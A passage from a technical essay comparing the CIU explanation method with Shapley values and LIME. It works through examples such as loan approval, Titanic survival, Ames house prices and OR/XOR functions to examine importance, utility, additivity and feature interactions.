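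Främling also concedes that changing one feature will presumably change the CI and CU of the others, because it changes the context. The refused loan applicant has two completely transparent bars, 0.60 for income and 0.40 for debt. Adding both to the present probability of 0.20 would give 1.20, which is impossible. Once the applicant's income is high, the bar for debt disappears. So the plot is a guide to what to try first, which is all he claims for it, and it must be redrawn after each change.

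### Explanations in words

Because CI and CU have fixed scales, py-ciu can describe their values in words, as the R package does. For the boy on the Titanic, it prints that class has "very low importance" and that first class has "low utility". The user can change both the wording and the thresholds.

One label in the printed example appears to be a mistake. The text describes the boy's fare (CU 0.72) as "lower than average utility", but describes his number of siblings (CU 0.56) and the prediction itself (0.61) as "higher than average utility", even though both values are lower than the fare's. The numbers are unaffected, but someone reading only the words would get the wrong idea about the fare.

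Främling argues that SHAP and LIME scores have no such fixed scale and so mainly show how features compare with each other. This is a little unfair to Shapley values, because when the output is a probability, a score of −0.25 means a decrease of 25 percentage points. But calling that score "high" or "low" still requires choosing something to compare it with, whereas CIU has a reference range built in.

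### Comparing two cases

People often want to know why one case came out differently from another. Showing them two separate explanations does not answer this, as Främling points out, because they would have to find the differences themselves. CIU's contrastive score, with the other case's CU as the reference utility, does this for them. To explain why house A is more expensive than house B, each feature gets the score

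CI(A) × [CU(A) − CU(B)],

which lies between −1 and 1. Anjomshoae and colleagues had already suggested another kind of contrast, between the predicted class and the alternatives, since CIU gives separate values for each class.

Främling's example compares two houses from the Ames data, with predicted prices of $740,222 and $568,000. The basement of the more expensive house is rated about 14% better, and he admits that one might wonder what 14% means for a basement. The formula multiplies the basement's importance by the difference in utility between the two basements, so 14% could mean a fairly important basement that is slightly better or a less important one that is much better. The contrastive score is therefore an influence score, and it mixes importance and utility in the way Främling criticizes. Showing the CI and both CU values next to the score would fix this.

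The comparison also depends on which house comes first, because it uses the importance calculated for house A. In a linear model the order makes no difference, and the scores add up to the difference between the two predictions as a share of the output range. Neither is guaranteed in other models. Shapley values can do better here, because if the software fills in unknown features from house B instead of from average data, the scores for house A add up exactly to the difference in price.

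### Groups of features

Främling trained a gradient boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, to predict the sale prices of the 2,930 houses in the Ames data from the other 80 features. Eighty bars, one for each feature, would be too many to read, and strong correlations between the features are another problem. If a model uses both a garage's area and the number of cars it holds, changing either one alone may barely change the predicted price, even though the garage as a whole matters.

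Intermediate concepts solve both problems. Främling defined nine:

- garage
- basement
- lot
- access
- house type
- house aesthetics
- house condition
- first-floor surface
- above-ground living area

The top-level plot for an expensive house has one bar for each group of features, such as the house's condition. A reader who wants more detail on condition can open a further plot that shows a bar for each feature in that group.

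Främling chose these groups by common sense and says they could be adapted to each reader. He thinks this is more useful than forming groups from correlations in the data. Two of his groups overlap, because the code puts one data column in both "house type" and "house condition", so a change to that column counts towards both bars.

Shapley values can also be grouped by adding them up, but positive and negative scores inside a group then offset each other, and the total can be small even when the group matters a lot. Contextual influence has the same weakness. In the Titanic example from the R package, the concept FAMILY combined one very good value with one very bad one, and its contextual influence is 0.55 × (0.593 − 0.5) = 0.05. A reader would take FAMILY for a minor factor, although changing the boy's family could move his chance of survival across more than half of the possible range.

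### How much of this is new?

CI and CU come from input-output plots, which many people use under other names. Främling used them as early as 1996, while the paper usually credited with individual conditional expectation plots is from 2015. The textbook chapter *Ceteris-paribus Profiles* gives a random forest's predictions for Henry, a 47-year-old man in first class on the Titanic. His predicted chance of survival is 0.246. It would be 0.054 in second class, 0.100 in third, 0.454 as deck crew, 0.096 as engineering crew and 0.092 as restaurant staff. These six values are enough to calculate CIU. The importance of class is 0.454 − 0.054 = 0.40, and the utility of first class is (0.246 − 0.054) / 0.40 = 0.48. The influence is −0.01, so Henry's class is also a nearly null explanation on real data.

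Others have noticed the gap Främling complains about. In *Ceteris Paribus Plots*, a chapter of his textbook, Christoph Molnar writes that attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME do not show how sensitive a prediction is to changes, and he recommends ceteris paribus plots as a complement. He places the plots for all features side by side on the same vertical scale. For a model of bicycle rentals on a fine winter day, he judges importance by eye when he sees that the number of rentals two days earlier could change the prediction most, and utility when he sees that a higher temperature would have been better.

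There is also a rival measure of importance based on the same plots. Biecek and Burzykowski, in *Ceteris-paribus Oscillations*, take the average distance between the curve and the present prediction:

oscillation = average of |output at z − present output|,

where z runs over the feature's possible values. In the four-feature linear model with every input at 0.5, and with z spread evenly between 0 and 1, the oscillations are 0.1, 0.075, 0.05 and 0.025. This puts the features in the same order as CI. So CIU is not the only way to avoid a null explanation.

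If x₁ moved from 0.5 to 0, its oscillation would double to 0.2, because the present output would then lie at one end of the curve, but its CI would stay at 0.4. CI therefore separates importance from the present value more cleanly than oscillation does, at least in a linear model. However, an average is less sensitive than a maximum to one extreme point on the curve. Biecek and Burzykowski warn that oscillations show which features matter but not how they affect the prediction, so readers should always see the plots as well. CU supplies part of this missing information in a single number.

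Unlike the potential influence plot, counterfactual explanations give specific changes to the inputs that would produce a different result, such as "you would have got the loan if you had owed 5,000 euros less". *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) lists feasibility and sparseness (changing as few features as possible) among the standards for judging them. CIU checks for neither. Its advantage is that it shows the effect of every feature, including those the applicant should avoid making worse.

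The most distinctive parts of CIU seem to be CU and the use of the same two numbers for single features, groups and comparisons. Främling's 2024 paper goes further and describes its charts and texts as specific to CIU, meaning that to his knowledge other methods cannot produce them or have not been used to do so. He gives this as his reason for not comparing them with anything else. It is not a very good reason, because researchers could show some people a potential influence plot and others a chart of oscillations or Shapley values, then ask them all which feature to change. Främling names user studies as future work.

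### CIU in conversation with users

The explainable AI group at Umeå University thinks people should be able to ask for the reasons behind a system's decision, why the result was not a different one, how a change in the inputs would alter it, and why one option came out ahead of another. A fixed chart can answer only some of these questions. *Social explainable AI* aims to let people ask them one after another. In the edited book *Social explainable AI*, Rohlfing, Främling and colleagues (2026) define it as systems that adapt their explanations step by step as they interact with the user.

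Two of the chapters use CIU. Chapter 15, *Generation of Explanatory Content and Requirements for Social XAI* (Främling, Thommes and Wrede, 2026), identifies questions that a user might ask during such a dialogue and assesses how well different methods can answer them. It requires the answers to be consistent, whatever the question, vocabulary, level of detail or medium. It uses CIU to illustrate how one method can answer most of the questions.

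CIU suits this purpose because the potential influence plot, the verbal explanation and the comparison with another house all use the same CI and CU values. If a system took its reasons from Shapley values and its suggestions from a separate counterfactual method, an applicant might read first that income hardly mattered and then that they should earn more. Both statements could be correct, but the applicant would understandably be confused.

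In Chapter 16, *Exploration of Explaining Content*, Främling, Wrede and Thommes (2026) want either the system or the user to be able to lead the conversation, and they suggest that the two may need to create new concepts together. They outline how such a system could be built on CIU, where a new concept is just another group of features. If a home buyer cares about "work needed before moving in", the explanation could include a bar for it, provided that the model has features that describe it.

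When the book came out, Främling illustrated the aim with a model that values a house at five million. He wants it to explain the valuation first by the house's condition, size and location, rather than with a long list of technical parameters (Umeå University, *Umeå researchers take the lead in developing more understandable AI systems*, 2026). The Ames plots already come close to this, although someone still has to define the groups in advance and the reader cannot reply. In the abstract of a talk on implementing social explainable AI (sXAI) with CIU, Främling promises some reasons why "we probably won't see sXAI happening anytime soon".

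## The case for additive attribution: a baseline and shares that add up

The refused loan applicant's Shapley values, −0.25 for income and −0.15 for debt, account for the whole gap between a 0.20 probability of approval and the average of 0.60. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) describe such scores as answers to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where f(x) is the prediction and E(f(x)) is the average prediction. They criticize the method, but its defenders would accept this description and consider the question clear and the answer complete.

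Främling does not require CIU's contextual influences to add up in this way, though he notes that one could make them do so by rescaling. The same applicant's influences are −0.30 and −0.20, and their total of −0.50 is not the difference between any two outputs of the model. Rescaling would work well here, giving −0.24 and −0.16. It works badly when positive and negative scores nearly cancel. In the sombrero example, the influences are −0.078 and 0.09, while the output is above its average by about 9% of the output range. To match that, both scores would have to grow about eightfold, to roughly −0.65 and 0.75. Contextual influence can only range from −0.5 to 0.5, so the rescaled scores would have no meaning in CIU.

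A fixed sum also helps readers catch mistakes. Främling's 2023 paper prints seven Shapley values for the eight-year-old boy on the Titanic, whose chance of survival is 63.6% in its model. They add up to 0.754, so the average prediction would have to be −0.118. A probability can't be negative, so either the scores or their scale must be wrong. Readers can work this out without access to the model. CI and CU allow only a looser check, which the boy's values pass. CI × CU can't exceed the prediction, because changing the inputs can't push a probability below 0.

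### The conditions that single out Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee based their case for Shapley values on three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the baseline plus all the scores equals the prediction.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the instance gets a score of zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every subset of the others, its score does not fall.

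Their theorem, that the Shapley values are the only additive explanation with all three properties, is not quite true. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a University of Amsterdam bachelor's thesis (van Batenburg, 2025), gives a counterexample. Suppose a model's output is 0 with neither of two features, 1 with either one alone and 3 with both. One rule gives the second feature the 1 it contributes when added first, and the first feature the 2 it contributes when added last. This rule satisfies all three properties, yet it treats two interchangeable features differently. Shapley values would give each of them 1.5.

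The missing condition is symmetry, which means that features adding the same amount to every subset must get the same score. Van Batenburg proves that the Shapley values are the only solution once symmetry is included and the conditions are restricted to features that are present. The proof relies on Young's 1985 theorem about cooperative games. The gap in the published argument therefore doesn't change the values themselves.

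Shapley's proof uses slightly different conditions. Besides the correct sum and symmetry, it requires a score of zero for a feature that never adds anything, and *additivity*, meaning that the scores for the sum of two games must be the sums of the scores for each. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, outline why only one set of scores meets these conditions. In the lending model, for example, learning only the income accounts for −0.20 of the applicant's −0.40, learning only the debt accounts for −0.10, and the remaining −0.10 appears only when both are known. Income must get all of the first amount and debt all of the second, since the other feature adds nothing to it. Symmetry splits the remainder equally. By additivity, the total scores must then be −0.25 for income and −0.15 for debt.

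An auditor might well want these guarantees. The scores account for the whole difference, and a feature that the model ignores gets a score of zero. If a new version of a lending model relies more heavily on postcodes in every combination of features, the postcode's score can't go down and hide the change. Scores that add up correctly don't always have this last property, called consistency. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) discusses one example, Saabas values, an older method for tree-based models that violates consistency because it does not average over every order of the features.

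CIU has analogues of some of these properties. A feature that the model ignores has a CI of 0, and two features with the same role, range and value have the same CI and CU. Consistency doesn't apply directly, because CIU doesn't define what it means for a feature to be absent.

LIME has a weaker claim to them. Its explanation of the refused applicant added up to 0.24 instead of 0.20, and Lundberg and Lee trace such errors to the weights, which LIME's designers chose by rule of thumb. They show that a weighted linear fit produces exact Shapley values if a subset with s of the M features present has the weight

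(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)],

where C(M, s) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite when no features or all features are present, which forces the fit through the baseline and the prediction. For the applicant, the fit must start at 0.60 and end at 0.20. It must also come as close as it can to 0.40 (only income known) and 0.50 (only debt known), which have equal weights. The solution is again −0.25 and −0.15. This is the basis of Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP.

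### Is a null explanation a failure?

Shapley values explain why an output differs from the average. When every input of a linear model has its average value, the output is also average, so every Shapley value is zero. Främling writes that Shapley values then "fail in producing any explanation", but zero is the right answer to the question they address. The features do not interact, so any non-zero scores would have to represent nonexistent effects that cancel out.

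Users can change the baseline to compare the case with something else. Sarpong and Commey show how much this choice affects the scores, using the model x₁ × x₂ at the point where both inputs are 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1, because only x₂ has changed. Both answers are correct for their baselines. In Främling's four-feature example, a baseline of all zeros gives scores of 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, so the explanation is no longer null and the features rank in order of their weights.

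These scores equal CI × CU, which the solid parts of the bars show in Främling's potential influence plot. They still mix importance with utility, so changing the baseline resolves the complaint about null explanations but not the one about ambiguity.

The average is not always a natural baseline either. Kumar and colleagues point out that there may be no case whose output is the average. For example, the outputs of a model that returns only 0 or 1 may average 0.6, but no case gets that output. The usual reply is to compare with one or more real cases, such as applicants the bank approved. The user then has to choose those cases, and different choices give different explanations.

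The dispute is partly about which question an explanation should answer. An auditor who wants to know why one branch's applicants score below average needs a method that divides that difference among the features, while an applicant who wants to know what could change the decision needs something like CI and CU.

### When contextual influence equals the Shapley value

For one kind of model, the two influence scores are identical. Take f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where the weights are positive and add up to 1, and every input runs from 0 to 1 with a mean of 0.5. As in Främling's linear examples, CI then equals the weight and CU equals the input:

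CIᵢ = wᵢ and CUᵢ = xᵢ.

With a reference utility of 0.5, contextual influence is wᵢ × (xᵢ − 0.5). If the features are independent, the Shapley value is wᵢ × (xᵢ − mean of xᵢ), so the two are equal when the mean of xᵢ is 0.5.

For y = 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂ at (0.7, 0.8), both methods should give 0.06 for x₁ and 0.21 for x₂. Främling's software estimated the Shapley values as 0.065 and 0.208, while LIME gave 0.040 and 0.331. His table lists the contextual influences as 0.12 and 0.42, on the doubled scale of the 2022 paper.

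The equality depends on the mean of each feature's contribution being the midpoint of its range. Shapley values measure from the mean, and contextual influence measures from the midpoint. Several things can separate the two:

- **Skewed data.** Suppose that incomes run from 0 to 200,000 euros with an average of 40,000, and that income has a weight of 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, an applicant with 60,000 euros is at 0.3 and the average is 0.2. The Shapley value is 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.05, but the contextual influence is 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.10. The applicant earns more than most people and far less than the maximum, so the opposite signs are both right.
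- **A different reference utility.** A reference of 0.2 for income would restore the equality in this example. A reference of 0 for every feature would make the influences add up to the output itself.
- **Non-linearity.** In Främling's nonlinear function, the mean of x₃² is about a third but its midpoint is 0.5, even though x₃ itself is evenly spread. At his chosen instance, the Shapley value of x₃ is therefore slightly positive, while its contextual influence is −0.049.

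Weights that do not add up to 1 only change the scale, because CIU divides by the whole output range.

Främling could have avoided the disagreement over skewed data. His 2023 paper first defines contextual influence with each feature's expected utility as the reference, which would give the Shapley value in a linear model. He then replaces that reference with a constant 0.5 for all features. Zero then always means "averagely good", whatever the data set, but "average" no longer refers to actual people.

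### The objections of Kumar and colleagues

Främling takes most of his general criticism of Shapley values from Kumar and colleagues. Their main mathematical objection concerns v(S), the expected output when only the features in S are known. Calculating it requires filling in values for the unknown features. An *interventional* expectation draws these from the data, ignoring the known values, while a *conditional* expectation uses only values that tend to occur together with the known ones.

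Suppose a model uses only debt, and people with low incomes usually have high debt. The conditional version gives income a nonzero score, because learning that an applicant has a low income changes the expected output, while the interventional version gives it zero. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional expectations, but their general-purpose estimates assume independence and effectively produce interventional values.

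Both choices have drawbacks. The interventional version runs the model on combinations that may never occur. The conditional version requires a second model of how the features relate to each other, and its results depend on which features are listed. Kumar and colleagues prove this for a data set that contains the same feature twice. If the bank's file recorded debt under two names, the model's predictions would stay the same, but their formulas would change the refused applicant's score for income from −0.25 to −0.27 and the combined score for debt from −0.15 to −0.13.

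Defenders can reply that the conditional and interventional versions each answer a legitimate question. Someone looking for hidden discrimination may want the conditional version, because it can reveal that income is standing in for a protected characteristic. Someone testing what the program does with its inputs should use the interventional one. This reply is good as long as the explanation states which version it uses.

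CIU users don't have to make this choice, because the method changes one feature and keeps the others fixed. It never credits a feature that the model ignores, but it can't reveal when one feature stands in for another. Främling acknowledges that it also runs the model on unrealistic inputs. Duplicating a feature can also make each copy look less important, unless the user groups the copies into an intermediate concept.

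Kumar and colleagues also object to the additivity condition, because adding two games together has little meaning outside additive models. They quote game theorists who call the condition "mathematically convenient". For a product of independent features that each average zero, Shapley values give every feature an equal share of the output, however different the features' values are. One answer is that Young's theorem derives the same values from consistency, without assuming additivity. But Shapley values are additive whichever conditions one starts from. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) proves that, as a result, one can change which order of adding players raises the payoff fastest in a game of three or more players without changing any Shapley value.

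In another of their examples, a model gives the score 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A person with x = 1 gets 2, the highest possible score. The average score is 0, so the Shapley value is +2. Raising x further would lower the score, but the person might expect it to help, because the Shapley value is positive and x is already above average. Shapley values were never meant to show how to change an input, but people do read them as advice. CIU handles this case better, since a CU of 1 means that no change to x could improve the score.

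The remaining objections are about human users. Kumar and colleagues cite research in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP shows and still used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy. Another experiment found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. These results are a reason for caution about Shapley values, but they are not evidence for CIU. Kumar and colleagues say many of their criticisms also apply to other explanation methods.

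### Later proofs, repairs and their bearing on CIU

Huang and Marques-Silva tested Shapley values against a logical definition of relevance. A feature is relevant if its value belongs to at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero and an irrelevant one a non-zero value, sometimes in the same explanation. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that this happens because the formula counts some sets of features it should leave out.

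A defender may reply that relevance in this sense differs from average contribution to an output. The critics have since argued against abandoning Shapley values. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) propose a new definition of SHAP scores that avoids the flaws.

CIU passes half of this test. If changing a feature alone can flip a yes-or-no output, the other features' values cannot guarantee that output, so the feature must be relevant. An irrelevant feature therefore always has a CI of 0. But a relevant feature can also have a CI of 0. If a bank approves anyone with either a high income or a guarantor, each feature has a CI of 0 for an applicant who has both, even though either is enough for approval.

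*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) challenges the value of a correct sum. Its theorem covers methods that are *complete*, meaning that the scores add up to the difference from the average, and *linear*, meaning that in a model without interactions each score depends only on that feature's own part. Shapley values have both properties. The paper proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, such scores may be no better than guessing at showing how the output responds to changes near the instance.

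In a model with one feature, the feature's Shapley value is the output minus the average output. Reshaping the model's curve far from the applicant can move that average to any value, and so change the Shapley value, without changing the curve near the applicant. A Shapley value of 0.1 is therefore compatible with a curve that is rising, falling or flat there.

The paper also reports experiments on eight data sets, with ten neural networks trained on each and 20 cases explained per network. SHAP was close to guessing at telling whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to a feature. On simple tables of data, LIME and plain gradients (the slope of the output at the instance) could do better. This favours LIME, whose scores can follow the neighbourhood more closely because they do not have to add up. On images, no method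 did much better than guessing.

The theorem does not apply to CIU, because CIU is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times to answer a specific question, which is much like what CIU does. But CI and CU have a similar limitation. The curves y = x and y = 1 − x both give a CI of 1 and a CU of 0.5 at the midpoint, so you can't tell from these two numbers whether to raise or lower the feature. A large CI can also come entirely from feature values far from the current one. The input-output plot shows both the direction of the effect and where the output changes.

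Correlated features are a problem for both approaches. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order all at once. In their example of a credit model, retraining with a different random seed can change whether income or the debt-to-income ratio ranks first, and each does so about half the time. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. An audit based on one trained model could reach the opposite conclusion after retraining.

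Caraker and colleagues stress that SHAP is not at fault here. Their proof covers overall importance rankings from any single model, so a ranking by average CI has the same problem. They propose averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties between features that can't be separated. CIU's users could instead group income and the debt ratio into one concept.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) reports an argument by Verdinelli and Wasserman that the size of a Shapley value, as a measure of overall importance, does not correspond to anything tangible, such as a percentage of explained variance. This criticism largely does not apply to CIU, because CI is the width of a range that anyone can see on a plot.

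Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution is free of assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for studies to report theirs. For Shapley values, these assumptions include the baseline and how unknown features are filled in. A comparable report for CIU would need to include the input limits, the output range, the reference utility and the number of samples.

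## What happens when features act together

CIU changes one feature while the others keep their present values, whereas Shapley values average a feature's effect over every subset of the others. The difference hardly matters if each feature contributes to the output separately, but in many models the effect of one feature depends on another. To show how CIU handles this, Främling uses the logical functions OR and XOR, each with two inputs that are either 0 or 1. He gives only the CI and CU values. The Shapley values below assume that all four combinations of inputs are equally common.

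### OR: either feature is enough

OR gives 1 if at least one input is 1. The bank mentioned earlier, which approves anyone with a high income or a guarantor, follows this rule. Suppose an applicant has both.

Each feature then has a CI of 0 and an undefined CU, because the other one keeps the output at 1 by itself.

The average output is 0.75, because three of the four combinations lead to approval. Whichever feature comes first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each feature's Shapley value is the average of 0.25 and 0, or +0.125.

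The applicant can learn from the CI values that losing either the income or the guarantor alone would change nothing, but not that losing both would mean refusal. The Shapley values show that both features count in the applicant's favour. But the applicant could easily take +0.125 to mean that losing the guarantor would lower the model's output by 12.5 percentage points, when losing only the guarantor would not change it.

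*MinShap* (2026) describes this as a general problem with using Shapley values to select features. A feature that adds no information once we know all the others can still get a positive score, because it adds information when we know only some of them. The paper's example is a chain in which X₁ affects X₂, X₂ affects X₃, and only X₃ affects the outcome directly.

The OR case is also awkward for Främling, who criticizes Shapley values for null explanations, because CIU produces one here. The applicant has the best possible result, but the potential influence plot has no bars.

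### XOR: each feature reverses the other

XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ. A staircase light with a switch at each end works this way, because flipping either switch changes the light and flipping both leaves it as it was. Suppose the inputs are 0 and 1, so the light is on.

Either switch alone can turn the light off, so each has a CI of 1 and a CU of 1. Their CI × CU products add up to 2, although the output is only 1.

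The average output is 0.5. Knowing the position of one switch leaves the expected output at 0.5, and knowing the second raises it to 1. Each switch therefore contributes 0 when its position is learned first and 0.5 when it is learned second, so its Shapley value is the average, +0.25.

| | CI of each | CU of each | Sum of CI × CU | Joint CI | Joint CU | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
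| OR at (1, 1) | 0 | undefined | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.125 |
| XOR at (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 |

CIU correctly shows that flipping either switch would turn the light off. But a reader who sees two full bars might flip both, which would leave the light on. The Shapley values make it look as if each switch had contributed something by itself, although neither position alone determines whether the light is on. *InstaSHAP* explains that this happens because Shapley values divide the effect of an interaction equally among the features involved.

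### Why Främling drops additivity

Främling's tables list the sum of CI × CU next to the utility of the output. For OR at (1, 1), the sum is 0 but the utility is 1. For y = x₁ + x₂, the two columns agree in every row.

He presents the mismatch as intended, because CIU drops utility theory's requirement that features contribute separately so that importance can depend on the context. He also stresses that CI and CU are absolute values, whose meaning doesn't depend on the other features' scores.

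This answers the complaint about totals well. Either switch controls the staircase light completely, so it is hard to see why their importances should add up to 1. It works less well for OR, where two importances of zero leave out something the applicant would want to know.

The inputs of OR and XOR are statistically independent when all four combinations are equally common, although Främling calls them "clearly dependent". The effect of each input does depend on the value of the other. Correlated inputs are a separate problem, because changing one alone can produce a combination that cannot occur.

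### Measuring features jointly

Främling handles OR by varying both features together, as CIU does for any intermediate concept. The bank's output then ranges from 0 to 1, so income and guarantor have a joint CI of 1, and their joint CU is also 1. The applicant can now see that the two features together fully determine the output and that their current values are as good as possible.

A joint CI is not the sum of the separate CIs. *Do intermediate feature coalitions aid explainability of black-box models?* (Patil and Främling, 2023) illustrates this with the eight-year-old boy on the Titanic. In the paper's model, class has a CI of 0.212 and fare has 0.166, which add up to 0.378, while the concept WEALTH, which combines them, has a CI of 0.388.

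That is a small difference, but the figure for fare seems too low. In the same paper's breakdown of WEALTH, fare covers 0.66 of the group's range, which is 0.256 of the whole output range. The printed CU values imply that the lowest output was about 0.56 in both calculations, but the highest was 0.73 in the first and 0.82 in the second. Presumably the first search missed the fare that gives the highest output. With the second figure for fare, the separate importances add up to 0.468, well above the group's 0.388.

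*LUCID* (2026), another method for explaining single predictions, also needs group scores. It measures how much a prediction changes on average when plausible values replace a feature's current one. If a model uses both temperature and season, knowing one leaves few plausible values for the other, so both get low scores even if they matter a lot together. *LUCID* therefore replaces them together, and the group's score need not equal the sum of its members' scores.

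Even joint CI may not show how features combine. The function AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. At (1, 1), each input has a CI and CU of 1, and so does the pair. The same is true of XOR at (0, 1). But changing both inputs changes the output of AND to 0 and leaves the output of XOR at 1. For two features, the three-dimensional plot that py-ciu draws shows this difference, but there is no such plot for larger groups.

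### A group's range contains the ranges of its parts

Främling proves that the output range of a group of features contains the range of every smaller group inside it. Any feature in the larger group can stay at its present value, so the larger group can produce every output that the smaller one can. Adding a feature to a group can therefore never lower its CI.

This makes it safe to start with large groups. If the garage as a whole has a CI of 0.02, none of its features can have a higher CI, so the user does not need to examine them separately. A user who starts with single features and discards every one with a CI of 0 can lose important features. In the OR example, this would discard both of the features that decide the loan. Even a whole group with a CI of 0 may matter in combination with a feature outside it.

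The proof assumes that the number of samples goes to infinity. With a finite number, the search for a large group can miss an extreme that the search for a single feature found.

This can easily happen with the sombrero function. At (−7.5, −1.5), varying x₁ alone raises the output to 0.664. Varying both inputs can raise it to 1, but only points within about 1.5 of the centre give more than 0.664, and these cover less than 2% of the square. With the default of 100 samples, py-ciu would try the four corners, which are all far from the centre, and about 96 random points. In roughly 18% of runs, none of those points would land close enough to the centre, and the pair would appear less important than x₁ alone. Adding the samples from the single-feature searches to the group's samples would prevent this contradiction at any sample size, although it would not guarantee finding the peak.

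### Choosing the groups and searching them

Patil and Främling leave the choice of groups to a "knowledge engineer", such as a car insurance expert who sorts the inputs of a claims model into customer profile, customer history and vehicle profile.

Groups that are easy to understand may not put interacting features together. If the bank puts income under "finances" and the guarantor under "family", each group may still have a CI of 0, and the applicant is no better off than before. CIU takes dependencies between features into account automatically, as Främling writes, but only within a group, and only after someone has put the right features into it. His 2023 comparison of importance and influence covers only single features, so it does not test whether grouping helps.

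Testing every pair of features would help a little. The Ames housing model has 80 input features and therefore 3,160 pairs. At 100 samples per pair, explaining one house would take 316,000 predictions. But if the bank also accepts large savings, and the applicant has the income, the guarantor and the savings, then every pair of these has a CI of 0, because the third feature is enough for approval. Their importance shows only when all three are varied together, and 80 features form 82,160 groups of three.

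Large groups are also expensive to search. In py-ciu, the combinations of lowest and highest values alone come to 2ᵏ samples for a group of k numerical features:

- 5 features: 32 combinations
- 10 features: 1,024 combinations
- 20 features: 1,048,576 combinations

Categorical features multiply these numbers. Adding three features with five categories each to a group of ten numerical ones gives 128,000 combinations.

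Even so, these corner samples are of little use for a function like the sombrero, which peaks in the middle. The earlier R code needs only 40 samples at the limits for 20 features, but it misses most of the corners.

### Shapley interaction indices

Ordinary Shapley values cannot show whether features reinforce or duplicate each other, as *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) points out. The standard extension is the Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens introduced in 1999. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the version for two features i and j:

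φᵢⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all subsets S that contain neither i nor j. The second bracket measures how much the effect of one feature changes when the other is already known. With only two features, S is always empty and the weight is 1, so the calculation is short:

- **OR at (1, 1):** 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25
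- **XOR at (0, 1):** 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = +0.5

*n-Shapley values* combine these interactions with scores for single features, and the total still equals the difference from the average. For OR, each feature gets +0.25 and the interaction gets −0.25. Either feature alone could account for the whole difference, so the interaction subtracts the amount counted twice. For XOR, each feature gets 0 and the interaction gets +0.5, which describes the staircase light much better than +0.25 for each switch. For the refused loan applicant, income gets −0.20, debt gets −0.10 and the two together get −0.10, the same three amounts as in Shapley's proof.

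This addresses much of the criticism of single Shapley values, and nobody has to name the groups in advance. However, readers have to compare the sign of the index with the single scores to interpret it. According to *TN-SHAP-G*, a positive index means that features complement each other and a negative one means that they are redundant. But OR also has an index of −0.25 at (0, 0), where the single scores are negative too and the bank refuses an applicant because they have neither a high income nor a guarantor. These two shortcomings are not redundant, since refusal requires both.

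*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) also points out that the index does not distinguish between two kinds of negative interaction: two features can substitute for each other, or one can switch the other off. In the earlier lending model, debt makes no difference to someone with a high income. For an applicant with a high income and low debt, the index is 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.7 + 0.6 = −0.10, which is negative, as it is for OR.

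CIU does distinguish these two cases. With OR, both features have a CI of 0. In the lending model, this applicant's debt has a CI of 0, but income has 0.20 and the pair has 0.60. The unequal values show that income switches off the effect of debt. CIU fails to distinguish some other kinds of interaction, as AND and XOR showed, so neither method fully replaces looking at the outputs.

Interaction indices also take a lot of computation. Exact calculation requires the value of all 2ⁿ subsets of the model's n features, whereas the number of CIU's corner samples depends only on the size of the group. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation by evaluating a sample of subsets and training a model made of decision trees to predict the rest. They can then calculate the tree model's interactions exactly and, optionally,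 correct for its errors. Across 54 data sets, their method had lower errors than the previous best estimators, and it can handle more than a thousand features. The correction works best with fewer than 30 features. For interactions among three or more features, it can make the estimates worse even when the sample is large.

Computing pairwise interactions is now practical for many models, but people may find them hard to read. *FINCH* (2025) presents a tool for visualising interactions around a single prediction and reports a user study of it. The participants all had a lot of experience with machine learning, but they all struggled with the display of interaction effects, and only three eventually felt that they understood it.

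## Unrealistic inputs and the choice of value ranges

Every CI and CU value depends on the lowest and highest outputs that the search finds, and a single unrealistic input can produce either of them. Suppose a bank's customers range from children with savings accounts to company directors. To explain the prediction for a ten-year-old, CIU varies income over the whole range in the data while age stays at ten, so it runs the model on a ten-year-old with a director's salary. The training data contain no such customer, but the model still returns an output, which may become ymax.

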